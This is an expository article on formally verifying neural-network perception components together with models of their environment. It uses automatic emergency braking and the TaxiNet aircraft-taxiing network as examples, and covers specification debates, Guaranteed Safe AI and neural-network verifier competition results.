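# Verifying machine-learning components together with a model of their environment

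## What verification needs, and two systems used as examples

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes, because a proof covers every permitted input while a test covers only the input tried. Machine learning has made verification harder. A neural network is a function with thousands or even billions of numerical parameters, which training fits to example data. Such networks are now often used to estimate facts about the surroundings from camera images, such as the distance to the next car or the position of a taxiway's centre line. An estimate is right only if it matches the scene in front of the camera, and the harm a wrong one does depends on the machine that acts on it. To prove something useful about the machine, an engineer therefore also needs a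 mathematical description of its surroundings.

### A question with three inputs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual verification procedure as a computation on three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The verifier is a program that checks whether S satisfies Φ when it operates in E. If S does not, the verifier typically returns a counterexample, a record of one run in which the system violates Φ. If S does, some tools also return a proof or certificate. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes the same question as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the system, P is the property, and ⊨ means "satisfies". In Wing's example, M is a self-driving car that contains a learned vision model, and E includes traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings.

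Verification can also be inconclusive. *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, defines verification as a proof that the property holds for all initial states and all input signals, but notes that many procedures make only a best-effort search for such a proof. If the search fails, the result is "unknown", because the system may still be safe.

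E, the environment model, is the easiest of the three inputs to overlook. Writing it down makes the assumptions behind a proof explicit. For example, a proof that assumes dry roads in daylight does not extend to snow. A device driver's environment is the operating system, and the interface between the two is well defined. For a car in rush-hour city traffic, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry doubt that anyone can list all the variables E should contain.

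Φ can be a system-level or a component-level property. A system-level property describes the whole system in its surroundings, such as "the car never comes closer than two metres to an obstacle". A component-level property describes only one network's inputs and outputs, such as "a slight change in the pixels never changes the label". Engineers can usually write system-level properties precisely, but nobody has a complete mathematical definition of a component-level property like "recognises pedestrians".

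### The closed loop

A system that senses and acts repeats a four-step cycle. Let s be the system's true state, such as a car's speed and its distance to an obstacle, and let e be everything else that affects the sensor data, such as light and weather.

- The sensor produces an observation, o = g(s, e). For a camera, o is an image.
- The perception component computes an estimated state from the observation, ŝ = h(o).
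- The controller chooses an action from the estimate, u = π(ŝ).
- The physical system moves to its next state, s′ = f(s, u).

Combining these functions gives s′ = f(s, π(h(g(s, e)))). Engineers call this a closed loop because the new state s′ goes back into g and determines the next image. An error in ŝ changes the action, which changes the position, so the next image shows the scene from a place the system might otherwise never have reached. An open-loop check covers only a single pass through the network and leaves out this feedback.

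Designs differ in which of these functions are learned. In a system with a perception network, h is learned, while π may be ordinary handwritten code. In a system with a state-based neural controller, π is learned and receives the exact state, so o = s and the loop has no camera or perception step. Most of the verification literature has dealt with this simpler case, according to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). An end-to-end controller is a single network C that maps the image directly to the action, so the loop becomes s′ = f(s, C(g(s, e))) and there is no state estimate ŝ to compare with the true state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies loops of this form.

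The function g is hard to model because no formula gives the image that a real camera will record on a real road. An engineer can derive f from the physics of the vehicle and read h and π from the software. A proof also can't simply cover all possible images. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) puts the number of colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels at 256 to the power 1,800,000, which has more than four million digits. Nearly all of these images are meaningless noise. The images that matter are those that g produces for scenes the system may meet, so the verifier needs a substitute for g. One candidate is a renderer, which maps a description of a scene to the sensor data that the scene would produce.

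### Automatic emergency braking

The first running example is a car that brakes by itself when an obstacle is near. In Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia's version, a deep neural network detects obstacles in camera images, and a controller regulates acceleration and braking based on the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle. The car's response changes the camera's view, so the system forms a closed loop.

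The property is that whenever the car is moving, its distance to any obstacle exceeds Δ. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write it in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time:

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G means "at all times", AV is the autonomous vehicle, and x_AV and x_env are the positions of the vehicle and of an object around it. The formula has no terms for images, pixels or the network. Because the property applies only while the car is moving, a pedestrian who walks up to a stationary car does not violate it. A car that never sets off also satisfies the property, so some versions require progress as well. Geng and colleagues require the car to avoid a collision and to stop within a set distance of the vehicle in front.

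Akinwande and colleagues give a version with concrete numbers. The state is the distance d in metres and the speed v in metres per second. A perception network estimates d from a frame of 32 by 32 pixels out of the driving simulator CARLA. A second network maps that estimate and the true speed to a braking command u between 0 and 1, twenty times a second. The motion of the car is then

d′ = d − 0.05 v

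v′ = v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u)

The car slows by 2.53 metres per second each second with the brakes off, and by 7.93 under full braking. From 20 metres per second, full braking stops it in about 25 metres, so a car 30 metres from an obstacle is safe if it brakes at once. If the network overestimates the distance and the controller delays braking for eight steps, or 0.4 seconds, the car hits the obstacle. The same overestimate at 100 metres would be harmless if later estimates were good.

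### TaxiNet

The second example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes how the network takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line in degrees. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the camera sits on the right wing and faces forward, and a handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. TaxiNet is h in the loop and the only learned part.

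Păsăreanu and colleagues check two system-level properties from their industrial partner. The cross-track error must never exceed 8 metres in either direction, because beyond that the aircraft has left the taxiway. The heading error must never exceed 35 degrees, because the aircraft would be difficult to manoeuvre back from a sharper angle. Both limits apply to the true position and heading, so an aircraft 9 metres off the line violates the first property even if TaxiNet's estimate is 2 metres.

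Researchers often divide these ranges into bands to keep the analysis finite. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses five bands of 3.2 metres for the offset and three of about 23 degrees for the heading. That makes fifteen ordinary states, plus one error state for everything outside the limits.

Papers on TaxiNet set different limits on how far the aircraft may stray from the centre line. Boeing's main requirement in the 2020 study was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of it. Akinwande and colleagues use a looser limit of 10 metres and a smaller network, TinyTaxiNet, which works on greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. They also specify the controller, which sets the steering angle to −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂, where p̂ is the estimated offset from the line and θ̂ is the estimated heading error. The aircraft therefore steers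 back towards the line in proportion to both estimates. A modest error in p̂ makes the correction too weak or too strong. An error in its sign is worse, because an aircraft travelling parallel to the line would then steer away from it.

### What "safe" means under different environment models

An aircraft's camera can produce many different images from the same position across the taxiway, depending on the light, the weather and how far along the taxiway the aircraft has rolled. The environment model determines how the proof treats this variation, and therefore what "safe" means. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) classify the field's methods partly by this choice.

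In the simplest model, the factor e has a single value, so each state produces exactly one image. Geng and colleagues model the camera this way. The system is then "safe" if the single run from each allowed starting state never violates the property. A proof of safety can cover infinitely many starting states, but only one set of light and weather conditions.

A richer model lets the environmental factor e take any value from a set W of permitted conditions. "Safe" now means that no run violates the property, whatever values from W e takes along the way. Akinwande and colleagues define safety this way. Computer scientists call the choice of e non-deterministic, meaning that the model assigns no probabilities to its values, so the proof must cover the worst case. In Akinwande and colleagues' formulation, e may take a new value at every step, so the runs include impossible ones in which noon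 and dusk alternate twenty times a second. Including impossible runs does not weaken a proof, but it does produce false alarms. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry expect that for city traffic, such a model would produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful in practice.

The remaining option is a probability distribution over e. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the camera as a map from each position of the aircraft to a distribution over images, and ask for the probability that the aircraft eventually exceeds one of its limits. Somebody still has to decide how small that probability must be for the system to count as safe. Their analysis also assumes that the distribution of images stays the same over time and that the test images are independent samples from it, which a worst-case proof does not need to assume. A week of fog could break that assumption even if W is large enough to include the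 foggy conditions.

A worst-case guarantee is stronger than a probabilistic one. If no sequence of conditions from W leads to a violation, the probability of a violation is zero under every distribution confined to W. But a failure probability of one in a million does not rule out a particular low sun position that causes a failure every time. A model with a random input can still give a worst-case guarantee. Some camera models have such an input, and a verifier that checks every value of it within a range is treating the range as a set, so the result is a worst-case guarantee for that range.

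Whatever its form, E should cover the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system's makers intend it to work, such as road type, weather and light. If E is narrower than the ODD, the system will operate in conditions that the proof does not cover.

### Reachable sets and falsification

Most proofs about closed loops work with sets of states. The reachable set contains all the states that the system can get into from given starting states. For the loop above, a verifier can in principle compute it one step at a time. If R(t) is the set after t steps, then

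R(t+1) = { f(s, π(h(g(s, e)))) : s in R(t), e in W }

If no R(t) contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the verifier has computed. Verifiers can rarely compute these sets exactly. For many types of system, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system can reach a given state (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*). Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and perhaps some it cannot. If this larger set contains no unsafe state, neither does the exact one, so the safety proof is still valid.

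The braking car shows how impossible behaviours enter the analysis. Suppose the distance lies between 30 and 31 metres, the speed between 19 and 20 metres per second, and the braking command between 0.8 and 1. After one step the distance lies between 29 and 30.05 metres and the speed between about 18.60 and 19.66. A verifier that stores only these two ranges has to allow for a car at 29 metres with a speed of 18.60. No car can reach that state, because reaching 29 metres requires a starting speed of 20 metres per second and slowing to 18.60 requires a starting speed of 19. The surplus is tiny after one step, but every later step starts from the enlarged set. Over several seconds, the set can grow until it includes unsafe states that the real car would never reach. The verifier then has to return "unknown" or split the starting set into smaller pieces and repeat the analysis.

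Falsification is a directed search for a run that violates the property. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia define a counterexample as an initial state and a sequence of inputs that lead a simulation of the system to a violation. The search needs only a simulator of the system, so it works on components too large or too opaque for a proof. One counterexample refutes the claim that the modelled system is safe, but a search that finds none is inconclusive, because a run it didn't try may violate the property.

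## The argument that a perception network has no complete specification of its own

Software engineers usually specify a component by stating what it must return for every permitted input. One line is enough for a sorting routine: the output contains the same items as the input, in increasing order. Nobody has written such a specification for a network that recognises pedestrians. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Guy Katz call this "the problem of the missing spec" on a project page at Imperial College London.

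The usual argument that nobody can write a complete specification for a perception network on its own combines two claims. The first is that an output is correct if it matches the scene, and the pixels do not define the scene. The second is that how much an error matters depends on the machine that acts on the output. Either claim can hold without the other. A laser rangefinder can supply the true distance for every image in a test set, which settles what is correct for those images but not how large an error the car can tolerate. In an image-labelling contest, every mistake loses one point, so the harm is easy to specify, but the right label still depends on what was in front of the camera. An engineer has to model the sensor and the scene to deal with the first claim, and the vehicle and its controller to deal with the second.

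### Correctness refers to the scene

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, tried to write the missing line and recorded where they got stuck. A property of a program f normally has the form "for all x in X, Φ(f(x))", where X is the set of permitted inputs and Φ is a condition on the output. For a network that reads camera images, they could get no further than

for all x in ?, Φ?(f(x))

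The first question mark stands for the set of inputs, since nobody can describe which pixel grids show a real scene. The second stands for the condition on the output f(x). "The network detects every pedestrian" is such a condition only if one knows whether and where x shows pedestrians. A procedure that extracted this information from x without mistakes would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and nobody would need to verify the network.

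Some networks do not have this problem because their inputs already have a meaning. The neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, receives the position of the other aircraft as numbers, so engineers can write the network's properties as inequalities.

For camera images, Girard-Satabin and colleagues' way out is to put the simulator into the formula. Let g be a simulator that turns a configuration s into an image. Their s holds everything the simulator needs, including the weather, so it combines the true state with the other factors that affect the sensor. Their f is the network. The property becomes

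for all s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s)))

This formulation replaces both question marks. S is the set of configurations that the simulator accepts, and Φ can mention the number and positions of the pedestrians because those are entries in s. However, "pedestrian" now means whatever g draws as one. A proof would cover every image the simulator can produce, including untested ones, but it would cover real streets only as far as the simulator resembles them. Girard-Satabin and colleagues therefore ask that the simulated images be realistic and represent the range of cases in which the network will be used, though they have no formal test for either condition.

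They also split the network into a perception part p and a reasoning part r. The perception part should recover the configuration from the image to within a tolerance ε:

for all s in S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

An engineer could prove this once and then verify r separately for each country's traffic rules.

No network can satisfy this property with a useful ε if very different scenes can produce the same image. When two configurations s₁ and s₂ produce the same image, the network returns the same estimate for both, and that estimate can lie within ε of each only if s₁ and s₂ are at most 2ε apart. A street with a child hidden behind a parked van produces the same image as that street without the child. The engineer therefore has to restrict the property to what the camera can see and handle the hidden child elsewhere in the system, for example by making the car slow down beside parked vans.

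Girard-Satabin and colleagues illustrate the method on a toy task. A short Python script serves as the simulator and places one-pixel obstacles on a small black-and-white image. A network with two hidden layers should output "change direction" if there is an obstacle in the bottom half of the image, the danger zone, and "no change" otherwise. The team wrote a tool that translates a trained network into logical formulas, so that general-purpose solvers can search for an image on which the network gives the wrong answer. They write in the abstract that they verified the network, but the 2019 version contains no experimental results, which they promise for later versions.

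Even a successful proof would have been weak evidence for the general method. In the toy task an obstacle is a white pixel, so the image alone determines the correct answer and the simulator adds nothing to the specification. The team encoded the simulator as the constraint that every pixel equals 0 or 1, which allows every possible black-and-white image. They left encoding a realistic simulator to future work. That step is the hard one, because g must be written as a formula for the solver, and a modern graphics engine is a very large program.

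### The harm of an error depends on the rest of the system

The second claim holds even with a perfect simulator. For example, a car might brake at 8 metres per second squared once the estimated distance to an obstacle falls to 35 metres. If its perception network overestimates the distance by 15 metres, braking starts when the true distance is 20 metres. With no delays, a car travelling at v metres per second needs v²/16 metres to stop.

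| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result when braking starts at 20 m | Overestimate the car can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | stops 13.75 m before the obstacle | less than 28.75 m |
| 15 m/s | 14.06 m | stops 5.94 m before the obstacle | less than 20.94 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | hits it at about 9 m/s | less than 10 m |
| 25 m/s | 39.06 m | hits it at about 17 m/s | none |

The network makes the same error in every row. The error is harmless at 10 metres per second but causes a crash at 20. At 25, the car would crash even with perfect perception, because the 35-metre threshold is too short. If wet asphalt reduces the deceleration to 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 22.5 metres to stop and also crashes. The tolerable overestimate is 35 − v²/(2a) metres, where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration, so it depends on the threshold,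 the speed and the deceleration, none of which is a property of the network.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry conclude that engineers should specify the end-to-end behaviour of the whole system, or at least of a subsystem they can describe precisely. They think a formal specification of the learned component may be unnecessary, and perhaps impossible for tasks that imitate human judgement. To test the component, they would accept a "likely specification", which a program infers from observed behaviour. But if the network regularly misses cyclists at dusk, the inferred specification may treat that failure as normal.

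Seshia, Jha and Dreossi (2020), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, add a practical reason for starting from the system. Making a network robust takes computing power and training effort, which are wasted on errors that cannot cause a system failure. An engineer with limited resources should first find the errors that lead to a violation of the system-level property.

This second claim still allows requirements on the network. Once the threshold, the brakes and the range of speeds are specified, the formula above gives a definite limit on the error, and perception contracts generalise that calculation. But a limit chosen before those details are specified can't be expected to suit every car.

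### Similar scenes and similar pixels

Most early work on verifying neural networks avoided both difficulties by proving robustness to small pixel changes. A network C is locally robust at an image x₀ if C(x₀ + δ) = C(x₀) for every change δ smaller than some bound. This definition does not refer to the scene or the car, but it also does not guarantee correctness, since a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is robust at every image.

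The size of a change in the pixels is also a poor measure of the size of a change in the world. When the sun comes out from behind a cloud, nearly every pixel changes, but the right answer stays the same. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothes may differ from the background by only a few levels of brightness. Under a robustness requirement with a large bound, the network would then have to give the same answer whether or not the pedestrian is there.

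Seshia, Desai and colleagues therefore define robustness over scenes. Let S be a space of scene descriptions, covering the vehicles, pedestrians and road around the car, and let R be a renderer. A network f is semantically robust if

for all s, s′: if s ≈ s′, then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

The first ≈ compares two scenes and the second compares two outputs. The engineer has to define both. For a braking system, two scenes might count as similar if the cars' positions differ by at most 10 centimetres between them and the light differs slightly. The network's distance estimates for the two scenes should then be close, however much the pixels differ.

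The outputs should be numbers for this to work well. If "similar" outputs meant identical labels, the network would have to give the same label to any two scenes connected by a series of small changes. That would include every scene in S, except where S has gaps that small changes can't cross, for instance between a scene with one pedestrian and a scene with two. The same reasoning applies to pixel robustness if one demands it at every possible image.

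A constant network still passes, so semantic robustness has to be combined with a correctness requirement such as the one in CAMUS. Semantic robustness also depends on R and S, just as the CAMUS property depends on its simulator. If the scene space does not include a dirty lens, the property does not cover dirt. Seshia, Jha and Dreossi add that arbitrary pixel changes are still worth studying where an attacker might make them, but they propose prioritizing changes that can arise naturally in the scene.

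### The same argument in requirements engineering

The computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave made a general version of this argument in the 1990s, for ordinary software. In their terms, the machine is the computer that engineers build and program, and the environment is the part of the world that it is supposed to affect. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes three kinds of statement:

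- A requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to be true in the environment.
- An environment assertion E is a condition that holds there whatever the machine does. Later writers often call it a domain assumption.
- A specification S is a condition on the events and states that the machine shares with the environment, such as the signals on its wires.

The engineer's task is to find an S for which

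E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows by deduction from E and S, with no further knowledge of the environment. If E is false, software that satisfies its specification can still lead to disaster. In her summary of the pair's main paper on the subject, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), Zave writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that the number of people who enter never exceed the number of coins paid. The requirement is about entries, which the software cannot detect. The software receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. The paper therefore relies on two assertions about the environment. The first is that pushes and entries alternate, starting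 with a push, so entries can never outnumber pushes. The second is that nobody can push a locked barrier. Given these assertions, the software only has to keep pushes from outnumbering coins, which it can do by locking the barrier in time. If a visitor climbs over the barrier, the first assertion is false and the zoo loses a coin, even though the program has no bug.

A braking car has the same structure as the turnstile. The requirement concerns the distance to a pedestrian, which the software cannot observe directly. The software and its environment share a grid of pixel values and a braking command. To derive the requirement, the engineer needs an environment assertion that links the pixels to the pedestrian. The turnstile's equivalent is one sentence about a switch, but for a camera the link is the function g, which nobody can write down for real roads. Software already depended on its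 environment before learned perception, which made the crucial assertion much harder to state.

Jackson also describes requirements that no program can meet. A customer might want a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell passengers apart, so the customer has to change the equipment. The child behind the van is such a case, and the remedy might be another sensor or a lower speed.

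*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies the entailment to a learned pedestrian detector and a handwritten braking controller in the CARLA driving simulator. It writes the entailment as D, S ⊨ R, where D is the domain assumptions, and describes a search for permitted conditions in which the requirement fails. The detector, trained on a standard collection of photographs, consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. The paper attributes this failure to a hidden assumption that every pedestrian is large enough in the image to detect.

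They then compared several repairs. A larger version of the detector raised the standard accuracy score from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances. Changing the controller helped far more. With the original detector, the team let the car brake gently at 30 per cent confidence and fully above 85 per cent, and collisions with children fell from every run to 2 runs in 25. Fine-tuning the original detector on 1,000 labelled images of child pedestrians removed the collisions in the earlier failing scenarios in normal weather. These results bear on the claim about harm because the detector's accuracy score alone did not determine whether the system was safe.

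The experiments used only one simulator and few runs, with just five per type of pedestrian in fog. The team attributes the larger detector's failure to its extra computing time of 1.6 milliseconds per image, which is doubtful because a car at 20 metres per second travels only about 3 centimetres in that time. A car that brakes at 30 per cent confidence will presumably also brake more often when nothing is there, which a requirement about collisions does not penalise.

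The entailment can also be too easy to satisfy. If D excludes fog, failures in fog no longer count against the system, and a D that contradicts itself entails any requirement at all. Bennaceur and colleagues guard against this by deciding which conditions belong to the operational design domain. They include 50 per cent fog as a condition the car may plausibly meet and exclude extreme fog. They cannot derive this decision from logic, because it is a judgement about roads and weather.

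### The case for specifying the network anyway

Few ordinary programs have complete specifications either, but engineers still verify them. They prove that a program never divides by zero or reads memory not allocated to it, and such proofs catch real faults. Someone who wants to specify perception networks can make the same argument for partial properties. A partial property is easy to write, applies to every vehicle that uses the network, and lets the network's supplier find defects before anyone has designed the car.

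Seshia, Desai and colleagues list several candidate properties. Invariance means the network gives the same output for all inputs in a group. A network that reports whether an image contains a car should give the same answer if the car moves sideways or appears larger. Monotonicity means the output respects an ordering of the inputs. If a loan-approval network accepts one applicant, it should also accept an otherwise identical applicant with a higher income.

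The loan example works because income is an input. For images, which changes should not affect the output depends on the task. On a flat road, a car that appears lower in the image is usually nearer. A detector should ignore that shift, but a distance estimator must respond to it. Checking either property also requires knowing which pixels belong to the car, so defining the groups still requires information about the scene.

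A more ambitious approach bases the requirement on human performance. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either. They collected judgements from about 2,000 people on images altered in eight ways, used these to set a numerical limit for each kind of alteration, and checked 13 existing image classifiers against the limits. They found reliability gaps that other methods missed.

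This is probably the best answer to the first claim. It replaces an impossible definition of "pedestrian" with a measurement, and a program can check the result without a simulator of the street. But the eight alterations are a small environment model, chosen because they imitate things that happen to real cameras, and the original images have to represent the conditions of use. The limits also come from people who label pictures, whereas a driver who overlooks something in one glance can look again. Whether a given error rate is acceptable still depends on the car's speed and braking strength.

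Another approach uses a second network to define the missing concept. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) allows specifications to contain neural networks. To express "the vehicle stops at a stop sign", one can take a separately trained stop-sign detector d and require the controller to output "stop" for every image x in which d reports a stop sign. A verifier can handle this with existing tools because d is just another network in the formula.

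Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, take the concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. They learn a map between CLIP's internal representations and those of the classifier under test, so they can write properties in terms of words and check them on the classifier.

These specifications can express properties that no formula over pixels can, and they can reveal disagreements between two networks that should agree. But they depend on the second network's accuracy. If the detector and the controller both miss a sign half covered by snow, the implication holds and the verifier reports success. If the detector detects a stop sign in meaningless noise, the verifier may return that noise as a counterexample, unless the specification also restricts x to plausible images, which was the first question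 mark in CAMUS. With a vision-language model, the learned map between the two representations can also introduce errors. Someone has to measure how well the second network recognises real signs in the intended conditions, so verification still depends on the environment.

Partial properties are worth proving, as defenders of component specifications argue, but none of these approaches yields a complete specification that is independent of context. Each still depends on context through the choice of image groups, the sample of human judgements or the training data of another model.

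### Guaranteed Safe AI and the validity of the world model

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, which extends the demand for an environment model to AI in general. A world model replaces the environment model E and describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification replaces the property Φ and defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system's outputs satisfy the specification according to the world model. The AI system would act on the world only through this arrangement.

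The most common objection is that nobody can produce a world model good enough to support a guarantee. Even a flawless proof can be worthless if the model is wrong. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) similarly warns that reusing a faulty model learned from data can spread its error to every certification based on it, so such models have to be validated before use.

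*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that no model matches the world exactly, but argues that a model only needs to be a sound over-approximation of it. For example, a model can correctly imply that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. A model can also leave out detail that does not matter for the task. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beats most human players. The paper acknowledges that the springs have no certified limit on their error, so this example supports the usefulness of simplified models more than their soundness.

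A second safeguard, used after deployment, is a monitor that compares sensor readings with what the world model allows. If they disagree, the system switches to a simpler, more cautious controller. In one such design, the verifier only has to show, over the next two steps or so, that the backup controller could still return the system to safety, rather than prove that the advanced controller will always be safe.

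In a comment below the defence, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is one of the critiques under discussion, calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound over-approximations tight enough to be useful. He asks for a demonstration project instead of more papers. He approves of monitoring but thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless. Another sceptic, commenting on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), argues that permission to be cautious hardly helps, because most of the work is in building a model that predicts the world at all well. For an AI system that writes software, the world model would have to distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security hole.

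Hatfield-Dodds's point about monitoring seems mistaken. The guarantee has the form "if E holds, then the system is safe", and a monitor checks whether E holds. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend this approach, with assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and that the system can check while it runs. But a monitor that relies on the same camera as the controller also lacks direct access to the scene. When a detector misses a child, the estimates can look like those from an empty street, and the monitor cannot detect the error without a second sensor or other independent evidence.

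The objection about tightness is harder to answer for cameras. A sound camera model must allow, for each position of the car, every image that could occur there. A large set of images will probably include some on which the network fails badly, and the proof will then fail. If the engineer shrinks the set to avoid this, it may omit images that occur on the road. Whether a set can be small enough for the proof to succeed and still include every image that occurs is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a taxiway and a city street.

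The largest public effort behind these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that it had dropped a plan to fund specialised machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that plan to software tools for modelling and proof. The programme has also moved away from physical systems. ARIA cancelled its second call for applications in cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery, and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. First-phase projects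 on physical systems will run to their planned end.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and does not cite any difficulty with world models. Still, the changes mean that the next demonstrations will concern software and hardware, whose surroundings have documented interfaces, and will provide little evidence about cameras on roads. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann expects AI agents to produce proofs on a far larger scale than before. Ammann writes that, as they do, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. The thesis mentions car control units and robots that work among people only in a list of possible applications. The programme ends in late 2027.

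## Whether results about the network alone carry over to the system

Verifiers can prove partial properties of many networks even without a complete specification. An engineer with such a proof, or a good test score, would like to draw conclusions about the aircraft or car that uses the network. Most of the evidence on whether such conclusions are justified comes from driving experiments in simulators and from one collision-avoidance system, which researchers have studied closely since 2017.

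### What a network verifier proves

A network verifier receives a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. It tries to prove that

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y

The engineer has to give X in numbers, for example as a range for each input. Local robustness is the most common property of this form. If the network correctly labels the image x₀ as c, and f_j(x) is its score for label j, local robustness with radius ε means that

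for all x with |x_i − x₀,i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i: f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every label j other than c

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 lets every colour value change by one brightness level. Seshia and colleagues call the property "local" because it concerns one specific input.

Many of these networks consist of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) from a weighted sum z of their inputs. A verifier can pass ranges through such a network layer by layer. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output y = a + b. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so this method puts y between 0 and 2 and fails to prove the property y ≤ 1.5. The units can never both be 1, but two separate ranges lose that information, just as separate ranges for distance and speed did for the braking car.

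The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0. If x is at least 0, b is 0, and if x is at most 0, a is 0. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds everywhere. This method is called branch and bound. Its weakness is that n units that can each be on or off may require up to 2ⁿ cases. The best current tools use graphics processors to compute tighter bounds, so they need fewer splits.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

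*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of a yearly competition in which developers compare these tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

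Its results on seven of the sets show where the difficulties now lie:

| Problem set | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 45 small aircraft networks | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| YOLO, a reduced object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers with two or three layers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
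| Classifiers trained to be provably robust | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly one-bit weights | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in this table, and the winner solved all its instances, though in some of them only a single pixel could change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters and label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, yet the winner failed to solve more than a third of their instances at a radius of one brightness level. Another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200. That result is hard to check because the set's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so false reports of proofs would probably go unnoticed.

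Verifiers have bugs, like other programs. The organisers of a verifier competition recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which still came fourth, and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

Even where the answers are right, the sets X are small. MetaRoom is one of the more realistic sets because it uses physical camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes, but typical movements are a hundredth of a millimetre. A local robustness proof also applies only to the neighbourhood of one stored image, so it might not cover any of the 1,200 images a minute that a car records at twenty frames a second.

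### ACAS Xu and its single-pass properties

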